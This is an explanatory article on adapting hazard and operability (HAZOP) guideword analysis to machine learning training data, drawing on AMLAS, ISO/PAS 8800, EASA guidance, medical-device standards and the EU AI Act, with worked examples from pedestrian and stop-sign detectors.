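# Guidewords and parameters for training data, labels and data pipelines

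## What is a guideword analysis, and what changes when it examines data?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a method for finding out how a system could go wrong before it does. A team of engineers goes through the design piece by piece and combines short prompts, called guidewords, with features of the design. Guidewords include "no", "more" and "reverse", and a feature might be the flow in a pipe. For each combination, such as "no flow", the team asks whether that departure from the plan could happen and what would follow.

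Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the method in the 1960s, according to *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). It spread through the chemical industry after 1974, when an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. Oil, food and water companies adopted it later, according to *Hazard & Operability Studies* by the safety consultant Lihou. The current international standard, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), also covers software, and its definitions include data as a kind of material.

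### The vocabulary, worked through on a pipe

The team begins by dividing the system into nodes, pieces small enough that someone can state the purpose of each. Node size is a matter of judgement, because the team may miss things in nodes that are too large, and nodes that are too small make the study slow. DOE (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook, gives the example of a cooling-water system that a study leader could treat as one, two or three nodes.

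For each node, the team states the design intent, which IEC defines as the "designer's desired, or specified range of behaviour". In Lihou's example of a section of cooling pipe, the intent is to circulate water continuously at a given starting temperature and flow rate. Flow and temperature are parameters of that node. Combining a guideword with a parameter gives a deviation, so "no" and "flow" give "no flow". In 2001 IEC defined a deviation as a "departure from the design intent". The 2016 edition omits the word from its list of terms but uses it throughout.

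The IEC standard calls a node a "part," a parameter a "property" or "characteristic," and a safeguard a "control," as the consultancy Primatech explains in *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017).

IEC lists eleven example guidewords, and a team may add its own before the study starts. The meanings below follow IEC and the plainer wording in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016). Most of the plant examples come from *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022), a review of the method.

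| Guideword | Meaning | Example in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | No part of the intention happens | No flow |
| More | Quantitative increase | Higher temperature |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Lower flow rate |
| As well as | The whole intention happens, with additions | Impurities in the stream |
| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | Only part of a fluid transfer takes place |
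| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | Backflow in a pipe |
| Other than | Something quite different happens instead | Transfer of the wrong material |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | A step starts ahead of schedule |
| Late | Too late by the clock | A step starts behind schedule |
| Before | Too soon in the sequence | Heating precedes a step that it should follow |
| After | Too late in the sequence | Mixing follows a step that it should precede |

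Some pairs of guideword and parameter are meaningless. Lihou points out that "no temperature" would be absolute zero. IEC therefore shows guidewords and parameters as a matrix with some empty cells, and the leader usually chooses the useful pairs in advance.

Lihou works through one cell in full. A pump draws a dosing chemical from a tank through a strainer and sends it to a vessel where a mixture separates. The deviation is no flow. A possible cause is that impurities from the tank have blocked the strainer. Novices often confuse causes with deviations, and Lihou stresses that a failed pump or a blocked strainer is never itself the deviation. The consequence is incomplete separation in the vessel, and perhaps damage to the pump. A safeguard is anything already in place that prevents the cause or limits the consequence. In this example, a pressure gauge after the pump might reveal the problem.

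The team then decides whether it needs an action and looks first for one that removes the cause. It could fit a strainer where the road tankers unload, to keep impurities out of the tank, or ask whether the pump needs its strainer at all. If it can't remove the cause, it could add a gauge and alarm across the strainer, or a twin strainer that operators can switch over and clean.

The team must ignore safeguards when it judges a consequence. Lihou gives the example of a valve that closes by itself and sets off an alarm in the control room. A team that relied on the alarm might write "minimal consequences". If it traced the effects of the closure, it might find that upstream pressure could cause a leak and a fire within three minutes, and the alarm would then seem inadequate.

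### A set of road images in place of the pipe

In supervised learning, developers fit a machine learning model to examples with known answers, called labels. The label for a road photograph, for instance, might be a box around each pedestrian. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs come close to the labels. Developers use a training set for this adjustment, a validation set to compare versions and choose settings, and a held-back test set to estimate how well the finished model will do on new examples.

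The steps from collection to training make up the data pipeline. After collecting the data, developers ingest it by loading the files into storage in a common format. They then clean and otherwise preprocess the data, have people or software label it, and split it into the three sets. They may also augment the training set with altered copies, such as mirrored or darkened images. A node can be a whole dataset or any one of these steps.

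*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which a learned pedestrian detector passes its results to a braking controller that follows fixed rules. We can treat the detector's training set as the node. Its design intent, in invented figures, might be 100,000 road images, including 20,000 from night drives because the car will run at all hours. The parameter is the number of night images. "Less flow" then becomes "fewer night images than intended", for example 4,000. Two lines of a worksheet might read as follows.

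| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer night images than intended | Recording crews worked day shifts | The detector may miss pedestrians after dark | A count of images by hour, before training | Schedule night drives; allow daytime use only until the images arrive |
| Fewer night images than intended | A cleaning script deleted dark frames as camera faults | The detector may miss pedestrians after dark | A log of deleted frames | Correct the script and restore the frames |

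The rule about safeguards also applies to data. Testing is a safeguard, but it can miss the shortage of night images. If the developers split the test set from the same recordings, it has the same shortage, and the detector can still score well.

### Why data is harder to examine

In this example somebody had already decided on 20,000 night images, but often nobody has made such a decision. According to the IEC, the value of a HAZOP depends on a complete and accurate description of the design, including its intent. A pipe normally comes with a drawing, but assumptions about where a learned system will operate often stay implicit in the choice of training set, as *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) points out. According to *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025), data requirements cover size, balance and completeness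 but often leave out the properties of the labels.

For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling for driving systems. One of them said that defining labelling requirements was "mostly an ad hoc process" that evolves alongside data collection. The paper also reports uncertainty over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, and until someone settles that, no team can call the label on a construction worker wrong.

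The difference between pipes and data is probably one of degree, though. Some carmakers and suppliers in the same interviews had version-controlled labelling guidelines, and a sample of 20 hand-picked people cannot show how common either practice is. Plants have unwritten intentions too. Lihou's example is corrosion, which a design may never mention even though everybody intends the pipe to corrode no faster than expected. Developers can also write down more of what they intend for the data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an approach in which they map each safety requirement, and each aspect of the operating domain (the conditions in which the model will work), to a requirement on the dataset, which gives a team something to measure deviations against.

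The consequence column is also harder to fill in. An engineer who knows the pump can say during the meeting what a blocked strainer does, but nobody there can say what 16,000 missing night images do, because the effect appears only after training and depends on the learning algorithm, the model and how far the daytime images make up for the loss. A HAZOP worksheet can record that a consequence is unknown. In DOE's worksheet for a line carrying hydrogen fluoride, a toxic and corrosive chemical, the entry for low flow includes "consequence unknown", and the action is to find out. For data, finding out may mean training the detector twice, with and without the extra night images, and comparing the results. A long worksheet could require many such runs.

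Another difficulty is that the data partly serves as the specification. In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) compare machine learning with ordinary safety-related software, where engineers break high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, into low-level requirements, which tell programmers how to do it, often in formulae or near-code. In machine learning, nobody writes the low-level requirements for the model's behaviour, which comes from the training data together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the model. Banks and Ashmore therefore treat training data as an abstract form of the low-level requirements. They add that if engineers could specify the exact behaviour they wanted, machine learning would arguably be the wrong choice for a safety-related job. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous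 Systems* (2025) likewise describes training data as in effect an encoding of the requirements.

Banks and Ashmore then take seven qualities that DO-178C, a software standard for aircraft, demands of low-level requirements, and turn them into nine areas where developers need confidence in their data. Their illustration is a fictional neural network that judges from motion, height and airspeed readings whether an unmanned aircraft is in the air, on approach, landing or landed. The data should:

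1. Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements. Unusual recordings need a close look, and synthetic ones call for detailed knowledge of both the aircraft and the tool that generates them.
2. Contain no bias. Recorded landings cover only some conditions, and a tool that generates more data from them can amplify the gap.
3. Be sufficient, in variety as well as number. Where data is sparse, the operator may have to restrict the aircraft's use until more arrives.
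4. Be correct in syntax and meaning. Simple tools can check structure and ranges. Checks on meaning are harder and include tests for poisoning, in which an attacker alters a small fraction of the data.
5. Address normal and robustness behaviours. One robustness case is a height reading of 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing.
6. Be self-consistent. A very smooth landing in the wet can give readings that look like flight but carry the label "landing".
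7. Conform to standards.
8. Suit the target computer, the one that runs the software in use.
9. Be verifiable.

Banks and Ashmore regard the last three as unchanged from traditional software, though they concede that direct verification may be impossible. Each of the seven older demands corresponds to at least one of the nine areas, and from this they infer that the nine are necessary, though perhaps not sufficient. That inference looks too strong, because the mapping shows that the nine areas cover the old list but not that every area is needed. For example, they match freedom from bias only to algorithmic correctness, which two other areas also cover. They offer the list for others to test, and it is a reasonable first set of parameters.

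If, as they argue, the training data supplies the detailed intent, a HAZOP team has no more detailed document to check it against. A photograph with an unmarked pedestrian is then more like a bad rule, under which the detector should ignore such people, than like a line of code that breaks a rule. IEC treats verifying the design intent as outside a HAZOP and asks only that the leader make sure the intent is accurate before starting. A team examining training data cannot set the question aside so easily, but it can still check the data against the high-level requirements, the labelling guidelines and a description of the operating domain, if these exist.

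### Data defect, model error and hazard

A shortage of night images is a data defect. If the trained detector then misses a pedestrian after dark, that is a model error. The hazard is a state of the whole car, which is moving towards the pedestrian without braking. Harm occurs only if the car hits the pedestrian.

How easily a detection error leads to a hazard depends on the system. In the two-part design in *From Failure to Alignment*, the controller brakes when the detector reports a pedestrian within a set threshold, so missing a pedestrian can quickly create a hazard. A radar that can apply the brakes independently could prevent that. The same error endangers nobody in software that counts passers-by for a shop. Hazards can also arise without a data defect, since a controller that brakes too late is dangerous even when every detection is correct.

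The IEC defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm", which is broad enough to cover a defect, an error or a dangerous state of the car, and published worksheets mix them. For example, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) lists "low prediction accuracy" in its column for latent hazards and threats, though under a narrower definition of hazard it would be a model error.

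HAZOP assumes that deviations from design or operating intentions cause risk events, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). For training data, that assumption has to hold both from defect to model error and from model error to hazard. Banks and Ashmore doubt that anyone can predict a trained model's behaviour well enough to identify hazards from it. Engineers can instead contain the behaviour with monitors and alternative controls around the model, but Banks and Ashmore warn that this could cancel the benefit of using machine learning.

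## What does the AMLAS safety method require of training data?

The AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) method requires developers to write down what a dataset should contain, which supplies the design intent that a HAZOP needs. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York published the first version as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give a more recent account in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

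Developers who follow AMLAS produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. It mainly addresses supervised learning.

### From a braking rule to a set of images

The data stage starts from the machine-learning safety requirements, which developers have derived from the safety requirements on the whole system. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through an example in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, using an earlier form of the York process. In it, a self-driving car approaches a crossing on a British road in daylight and must stop if a pedestrian is crossing. This rule becomes several narrower requirements for the object detector.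 When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it. It must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame out of five, and it must place each one within 50 centimetres of their true position. It must also work throughout the operating domain and cope with defined failures elsewhere in the car.

Any mistake in the numbers carries over into the data requirements. Gauerhof and colleagues justify the 50 metres with a car that travels at 60 km/h and loses about 20 km/h every second. That car stops in three seconds, but it covers only about 25 metres because it is slowing down throughout. It would cover 50 metres in that time if it did not brake. The larger figure may be a sensible margin, but they do not present it as one.

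From here AMLAS has four steps, each with its own documents or datasets.

| Step | What the developers do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Define | State what the data must be like and argue that this is enough | Data requirements; data requirements justification report |
| Generate | Collect, preprocess and augment the data, recording their decisions | Development data; internal test data; verification data; data generation log |
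| Validate | Check the datasets against the requirements and explain any shortfall | Data validation results |
| Argue | Fill in a template argument with the evidence | Data argument |

The development data includes the training and validation sets. Developers use the internal test data to check candidate models. A separate team gathers the verification data and hides it from the developers, because the data is meant to make the model fail.

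The log records choices that the finished files would not show. In one example from the 2021 guidance, many patient records lack a blood pressure reading. The developers estimate the missing values from the patients' ages, and they have to explain in the log why that is reasonable.

The template argument begins with the claim that the data is sufficient. Two claims support it: that the data requirements are good enough, and that the data meets them. The second claim splits into four, one for each property AMLAS requires of data.

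The three datasets do not all have the same design intent. According to Paterson and colleagues, verification data must be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete, since it should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. A surplus of foggy images could be a deviation in the development data but intended in the verification data, so a HAZOP should treat the datasets as separate nodes.

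### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

The four properties come from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), which surveys ways of producing safety evidence and defines desiderata, or desirable properties, for each stage of development. Gauerhof and colleagues sorted their requirements for pedestrian detection under the four desiderata for data, and AMLAS kept the same four. Calinescu and Paterson also co-wrote AMLAS, and Ashmore co-wrote the list of nine areas adapted from aircraft software.

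**Relevance** is how closely the data matches the system's operating environment and equipment. For the crossing, Gauerhof and colleagues require that every image show a road from a vehicle's viewpoint, that the crossings be of types found in the UK, and that the camera be in a similar position to the one on the car. Evidence would include a list of filming locations and a comparison of the cameras. They checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements. JAAD did not meet the requirement on crossing types because it contained no British locations and no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic.

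They accepted JAAD's cameras because the resolution was compatible and the mounting position differed only slightly. That evidence looks thin, because they set the requirement on the grounds that lenses differ in distortion, darkening at the edges and colour fringing, and resolution does not indicate any of these. Elsewhere they note that the videos came from consumer cameras.

**Completeness** in AMLAS means coverage of the operating domain. Blank values are handled in preprocessing. The crossing data must include a sufficient range of weather, lighting, pedestrians, distances and degrees of occlusion (how much of a pedestrian is hidden). It must also include images that reflect component failures, such as a scratched lens. JAAD had no fog, no sunsets and no running pedestrians, and most of its pedestrians were far closer than 50 metres.

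The usual evidence of coverage is a table that records the conditions in each image, so that the combinations can be counted. There are soon too many combinations to cover. In their example of a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues require images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The levels they list for these six features give 1,728 combinations, including impossible ones. Hawkins and colleagues accept that full coverage is not achievable for most practical systems, and ask developers to identify the gaps and explain why they are not a problem.

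**Accuracy** concerns errors that enter through measurement, preprocessing or labelling. Gauerhof and colleagues require a label for every pedestrian and a box that contains the whole person. The box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would fit. Testers measure the detector against these labels, so if a box cuts off an arm, the detector may appear to meet the 50-centimetre rule when it does not. Oversized boxes would mark empty road as occupied and could make the car unusable.

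Suitable evidence includes agreement between several labellers or an expert's check of a random sample. Gauerhof and colleagues found out which annotation tool JAAD's makers had used, but not how the makers had checked the bounding boxes, so the researchers could not tell whether the dataset met the requirements.

The 2021 guidance repeats the 10% rule almost word for word, but applies it to the boxes that the model produces. A HAZOP team would have to say whether an oversized box is a data defect in the labels or an error in the model's output.

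**Balance** concerns the number of examples of each class. The 2021 guidance extends it to features such as gender or weather, and gives the example of a model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training data came from men. The crossing requirement is that no class or feature be under-represented compared with the others. The evidence is a set of counts, which users of a public dataset may not have.

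Image counts can also be misleading. The stop-sign example requires an equal number of images for each sign in the British highway code, although cars do not encounter all signs equally often. The developers had too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so they merged these signs into one class. This evens out the counts, but the model does not learn to tell the merged signs apart. That may do no harm when the hazard is a missed stop sign, but the data no longer meets the requirement as written.

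### Deriving deviations from the requirements

A HAZOP can use Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements as its design intent, although they did not carry one out themselves. Here is one deviation for each property, with what they found in JAAD.

| Property | Design intent | Guideword and parameter | Deviation | Finding in JAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings are of UK types | Other than + crossing type | Foreign crossings in the images | No UK locations |
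| Completeness | Distances extend to those at which the car must decide | Less + distance | Only nearby pedestrians | Most pedestrians very close |
| Accuracy | Boxes are at most 10% larger than necessary | More + box size | Oversized boxes | No record of how anyone checked the boxes |
| Balance | Classes and features have comparable numbers of images | Less + number of images | Fewer images of groups than of lone pedestrians | Some groups, but no control over the numbers |

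The 10% limit on boxes is the easiest requirement to use, because anyone can find a violation by measuring. The five completeness requirements are harder to use, because each asks for a "sufficient" range of something and a team cannot easily say what "less than sufficient" would look like.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) deliberately removed the word "sufficient" when they adapted the requirements for *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They built a full AMLAS safety case for its detector, which they believe was the first from outside the York group. Their data had to cover, for example, all speeds from standing still to running at 15 km/h and all distances from 10 to 100 metres, so a dataset that stopped at 60 metres would clearly deviate from the intent.

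For balance, Borg and colleagues also had to decide what to compare the data with. In the Swedish figures they used, people under 20 made up 23% of the population, 27% of pedestrians in accidents and 12% of those in fatal accidents. They chose to resemble the fatal accidents, which gave them 12.5% children, and then raised the share of women from 31% to 37.5% for fairness. The same dataset would have far too few children by either of the other two standards, so "fewer children than intended" has no meaning until somebody chooses a standard.

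### Is meeting the data requirements enough?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the data requirements are good enough. Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, and claim only that good data requirements make it possible to develop one that does. The justification report has to support this claim. The guidance suggests including expert review and statistical analysis in the report, but it does not specify which statistics to use or what result would be good enough.

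The claim that a good model is possible is hard to refute before training. A detector's failure may be due to the learning algorithm, while a single success proves that a good model was possible. In practice AMLAS relies heavily on testing, and it allows for this by sending developers back to earlier stages. In one of its examples, developers find that a model makes more mistakes in bright sunlight, so they collect more sunlit images. This is a reasonable way to repair a dataset, but it works only if the test data include bright sunlight.

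Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD and measured its miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. For pedestrians in full view, the miss rate was 8% when they were 100 to 200 pixels tall and 47% when they were 50 to 75 pixels tall. Distant people look small, so JAAD's shortage of distant pedestrians may have contributed to the higher miss rate. However, small figures are harder to recognise in any case, and Gauerhof and colleagues did not train a second detector on data that met the distance requirement, so their results cannot show how much meeting it would have helped.

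For SMIRK, the justification report came from a formal inspection of the data specification. Reviewers from the partner organisations each read the document alone, from an assigned perspective, and then met to compare findings. The authors revised the text, and the reviewers checked the changes. An inspection like this can catch omissions and vague wording, but it can't establish how many images a detector needs. Borg and colleagues also drew up a matrix of data requirements and safety requirements. A cross means that a data requirement addresses a safety requirement "at least partly", but the matrix doesn't show how much it contributes.

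Borg and colleagues' test results suggest that meeting a data requirement is not always necessary or sufficient for a model to perform well. The specification called for every type of pedestrian in the operating domain, including children. The dataset as a whole met this, but the simulator offered only one child figure, which they saved for the verification data. The detector therefore trained on three adult figures and no children. It still found the child in 99.4% of the images taken within 80 metres, the range covered by its accuracy requirement, and in 76% of those taken from farther away.

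The data met the occlusion requirement, which asked for examples with different levels of occlusion but set no minimum number. Partly hidden pedestrians appeared in about 0.5% of the verification images, and the detector missed 165 of these 1,031 pedestrians, or 16%, compared with 2% of pedestrians overall. It still passed because the numerical limits applied to all the images together. Borg and colleagues recorded the weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour.

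Both results come from a very simple simulation with clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian at a time, so leaving children out of the training data could matter much more on a real street. But in this simulation, a HAZOP team that had entered "no children in the training data" and predicted that the detector would miss nearby children would have been wrong.

Borg and colleagues had more trouble with negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians. These occur naturally on a real road, but in a simulator someone has to script them. The detector learned to tell people from simple shapes only after they added cylinders to the training images. Their written requirement said only that the data must contain both positive and negative examples, and they included it partly to forestall questions from safety assessors. They consider how to specify negative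 examples for simulated data an open question. The guideword "as well as" might help a little, by prompting a team to ask what else could be on the road.

Other AMLAS users had difficulty before they reached the data stage. Paterson and colleagues report that for AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, the hard part was defining the scope and safety requirements, because sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. The team working on a system for diagnosing prostate cancer had to revisit its hazard analysis because a new hazard emerged only during deployment, when the team found that the model could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Data requirements derived from the original hazards might not have specified how completely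 the labels should outline the tissue.

Paterson and colleagues list justifying the four properties "from a safety perspective" as one of the method's open questions. The properties came from a literature survey, and a dataset could satisfy all four and still lack something that matters for a particular hazard.

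## How do other standards and laws define good training data?

AMLAS took its four properties from a survey of research. Standards committees and legislators have written their own data requirements for cars, aircraft, medical devices and high-risk AI in general. These requirements overlap a good deal, but they use "completeness" and "accuracy" in different senses. Most list qualities without requiring anyone to look for hazards in the data. The clearest exception is the standard for road vehicles.

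### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) covers AI, chiefly machine learning, in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO now lists it as "to be revised", so the details may change.

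Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, summarises the binding requirements on data. Hawkins, who also co-wrote AMLAS, prepared the summary for the British standards body BSI. Developers must:

- define a life cycle for their datasets that allows for repeated revision;
- identify the data properties that bear on safety and use them throughout the life cycle;
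- analyse the datasets for insufficiencies (shortcomings that might matter to safety), their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that address these insufficiencies and specify countermeasures;
- link the dataset requirements to the AI safety requirements.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by researchers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes the six phases of the life cycle. For the invented set of 100,000 road images, the developers might decide in the requirements phase that they need 20,000 night images. In the design phase, they decide how many of these to film and how many to simulate, and which metadata (such as the time and weather) to record for each image. In the implementation phase, they collect, prepare and label the images. In verification, they check the finished dataset against the requirements, for example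 by counting the night images. In validation, they find out whether the dataset suits its intended use. Maintenance continues after the car goes on sale, because roads and traffic change.

A dataset can pass verification but fail validation. If all 20,000 night images came from brightly lit motorways, the dataset would meet the required count but could still be unsuitable for a car that also uses unlit streets.

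### From a gap in the data to a dangerous car

Clause 11.4.3 of the standard is dedicated to dataset safety analysis. According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, the standard recommends analysing the dataset's requirements, design and implementation, and each analysis can lead to new requirements.

The required outputs of the analysis fit the columns of a HAZOP worksheet quite well. An insufficiency is a deviation, its root cause is the cause, the violated safety requirement is the consequence, and the countermeasures are the actions. However, the analysis traces consequences only as far as the violated requirement, not to a hazard.

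Clause 6.7 covers the chain of cause and effect. The terms in Hawkins and ISO suggest the following steps, illustrated with Hawkins's stop-sign detector, which must find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. Hawkins reports only the shortage of rainy images, and the later steps are possible consequences.

1. Dataset insufficiency: the training data has too few images with heavy rain.
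2. Functional insufficiency: the trained model is poor at recognising signs in heavy rain.
3. Triggering condition: the car drives through heavy rain.
4. AI error: the detector misses a stop sign in some frames.
5. Violated safety requirement: it finds the sign in fewer than 95% of the frames.
6. Unsafe behaviour of the vehicle: the car does not stop at the junction.

No step is certain to lead to the next. The model may recognise signs in rain from what it learned in dry weather. A few missed frames may not matter, because the camera records each sign in many frames, and the car's GPS position may also indicate that a stop sign is likely.

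In Hawkins's example, safety engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then work out how many frames the car needs to respond, and how far away it must detect the sign to stop without braking hard. This gives them the 95% and 80 metre figures. Hawkins gives no similar calculation for the data. As in the AMLAS stop-sign example, the dataset must include every viable combination of conditions, but the requirement sets no number of images. The developers in Hawkins's example judged that there were too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones, but the example does not include the number that would have been enough.

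The use case also shows how a repair can fix only part of a problem. The data requirements call for images of every sign in the British regulations and no foreign ones. The roughly 52,000 images came from Germany and covered 43 classes of sign. The developers removed the signs that do not apply in the UK, but that could not add British signs that German roads lack. A team that applied only "other than" to sign type might stop there, so it should also apply "no" or "part of" to check for missing signs.

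### Which analysis methods have people proposed?

The requirements in Hawkins's summary do not prescribe a method for the safety analysis. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* proposes four methods, each with brief examples of defects.

| Method | How it works | Example defects | Phases | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" | Missing night-time pedestrian data | Requirements, design | Takes much labour and depends on expert judgement |
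| Fault tree analysis (FTA) | Start from a hazard and work back to its causes | Lack of pedestrian examples | Design, implementation | Needs known hazards; becomes complex with extensive data |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Start from a failure in one component or process step and work forward to its effects | Labelling errors; omitted scenarios | Design, implementation | Can be exhaustive; may miss interactions between failures |
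| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Look for unsafe control actions in the interactions of the whole system | Shifts in the data distribution that cause model failures | Requirements, design | Needs expertise; produces many scenarios to prioritise |

The Qualcomm researchers recommend using all four methods, with HAZOP and STPA early to discover hazards, and FTA and FMEA for more detailed checking. This seems sensible, because a HAZOP team that starts with "fewer night images" may not know which hazard to expect, whereas a fault tree starts with the hazard and might never reach a defect that nobody has connected with it. But the researchers' example defects don't show that any method finds something the others miss. Missing night-time pedestrians, a lack of pedestrian examples and an omitted scenario could all describe the same gap.

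The paper describes its worked case study as applying safety analysis to derive dataset requirements, but the study contains no HAZOP worksheet, fault tree or FMEA table. Most of it checks existing requirements. One calls for at least 10,000 images, all annotated, and a dataset of 11,000 images fails because only 9,500 are annotated. The closest the study comes to hazard analysis is "error guessing", in which experts use their experience to suggest likely failures. They suggest that the model could mistake shadows for obstacles and that strong light contrasts could hide pedestrians. The proposed remedy is to add simulated shadow scenes to the test set. Hawkins's use case has no worked dataset safety analysis either, though it is not meant to address every requirement in the standard.

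Another requirement in the case study shows why a team should question the design intent as well as look for departures from it. It allows annotated pedestrians to be at most 70% occluded, which may keep out figures that labellers cannot mark reliably. But cars also meet pedestrians who are 80% hidden, for instance behind a parked van, and a dataset that follows the rule has no labelled examples of them. Applying the guideword "more" to occlusion would flag such a pedestrian as a departure from the requirement, when the problem may be that the requirement excludes a case the detector must handle.

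### Nine properties, and the evidence for them

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* takes nine dataset properties from the standard. Accuracy mainly refers to label quality. Correctness, or fidelity, refers to whether the data matches what it records in the real world. A complete dataset has all its required elements, including metadata, and covers the operating domain, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. A representative dataset has no distributional bias relative to the operating domain.

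Independence means keeping datasets separate. Developers violate it if, for example, they put neighbouring frames from one video into both the training and test sets. Integrity means that storage and processing have not corrupted the data, and temporality concerns ageing, drift and updates. The last two properties depend on records and procedures. Traceability means that another person can reconstruct how the developers used the dataset, and verifiability means that they can check it by an objective procedure.

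Hawkins uses the four AMLAS properties instead of these nine. The standard seems to allow this, since the binding text requires developers to identify the relevant properties and, in Hawkins's summary, does not fix a list. The Qualcomm researchers also say that other properties may be relevant in some applications. A HAZOP team therefore has to decide whether the standard's list suits the system before taking parameters from it.

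The Qualcomm researchers also looked for evidence of the nine properties in the publications for four real-world driving datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open and DAIR-V2X. All four had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability. The evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness was partial because the publications gave no measured rate of label errors and no explicit coverage targets. None had explicit evidence of independence.

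These ratings cover only documentation, so a dataset with no published error rate may still have excellent labels. The ratings were also lenient, since a single explicit mechanism or suitable artefact could be enough for a property to count. Even so, the results suggest that a HAZOP team using public driving data will often have to measure label errors and coverage itself.

### Guidance for aircraft and medical devices

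The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". The approach adapts the established process for aircraft software by adding steps for managing data, training a model and checking the result. EASA (2026) asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the data's quality and representativeness. Authorities should also ask how developers protected the datasets and how the evidence relates to the safety assessment.

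This guidance is still changing. EASA issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 and a proposed third version on 3 June 2026. In response to the EU AI Act, it also published draft specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to different areas of aviation.

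EASA also commissioned Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis to find out how developers could assess two of the properties, completeness and representativeness. Their report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives their views and not the agency's. The contractors identified more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties. They tried out academic methods and commercial tools, first on small datasets and then on aviation tasks such as detecting damage on aircraft and helping drones avoid collisions.

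No method isolated even a subset of these factors. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but experts had to interpret it. The tests on speech data produced nothing helpful. The contractors concluded that an assessment needs both a description of the operating domain and a trained model. Developers use the description to decide what to collect, then use the model's behaviour to find where to adjust the dataset. A HAZOP team can therefore list many coverage deviations before training but will probably have to add others afterwards.

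ISO 14971 is the risk management standard for medical devices. A supplement, ISO/TS 24971-2, explains how to apply it to devices that use machine learning, without changing its requirements. The final draft, ISO (2025), covers risks from data management, unwanted bias, training and testing, among other things. It has annexes on bias, identifying hazards, and examples of hazards and hazardous situations. Voting on the draft closed on 20 November 2025, and ISO moved it to the publication stage the next day.

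The medical guidance follows the steps of risk management rather than starting from a list of good data properties. Risk here means the probability of harm combined with its severity. For example, a team would judge a shortage of scans from older patients by how likely it was to contribute to injury and how serious the injury could be. The consequence column of a worksheet can therefore end at harm, but the team must still estimate how the shortage changes the model's behaviour.

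### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets data requirements that will be legally binding for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Training, validation and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". They must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", in view of the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, they must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. They must also take account of the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires.

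Article 10 lists practices that developers must follow, but it does not define any of these qualities or set thresholds for them. Developers must consider where the data came from, how they prepared it and what they assume it measures. They must examine it for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

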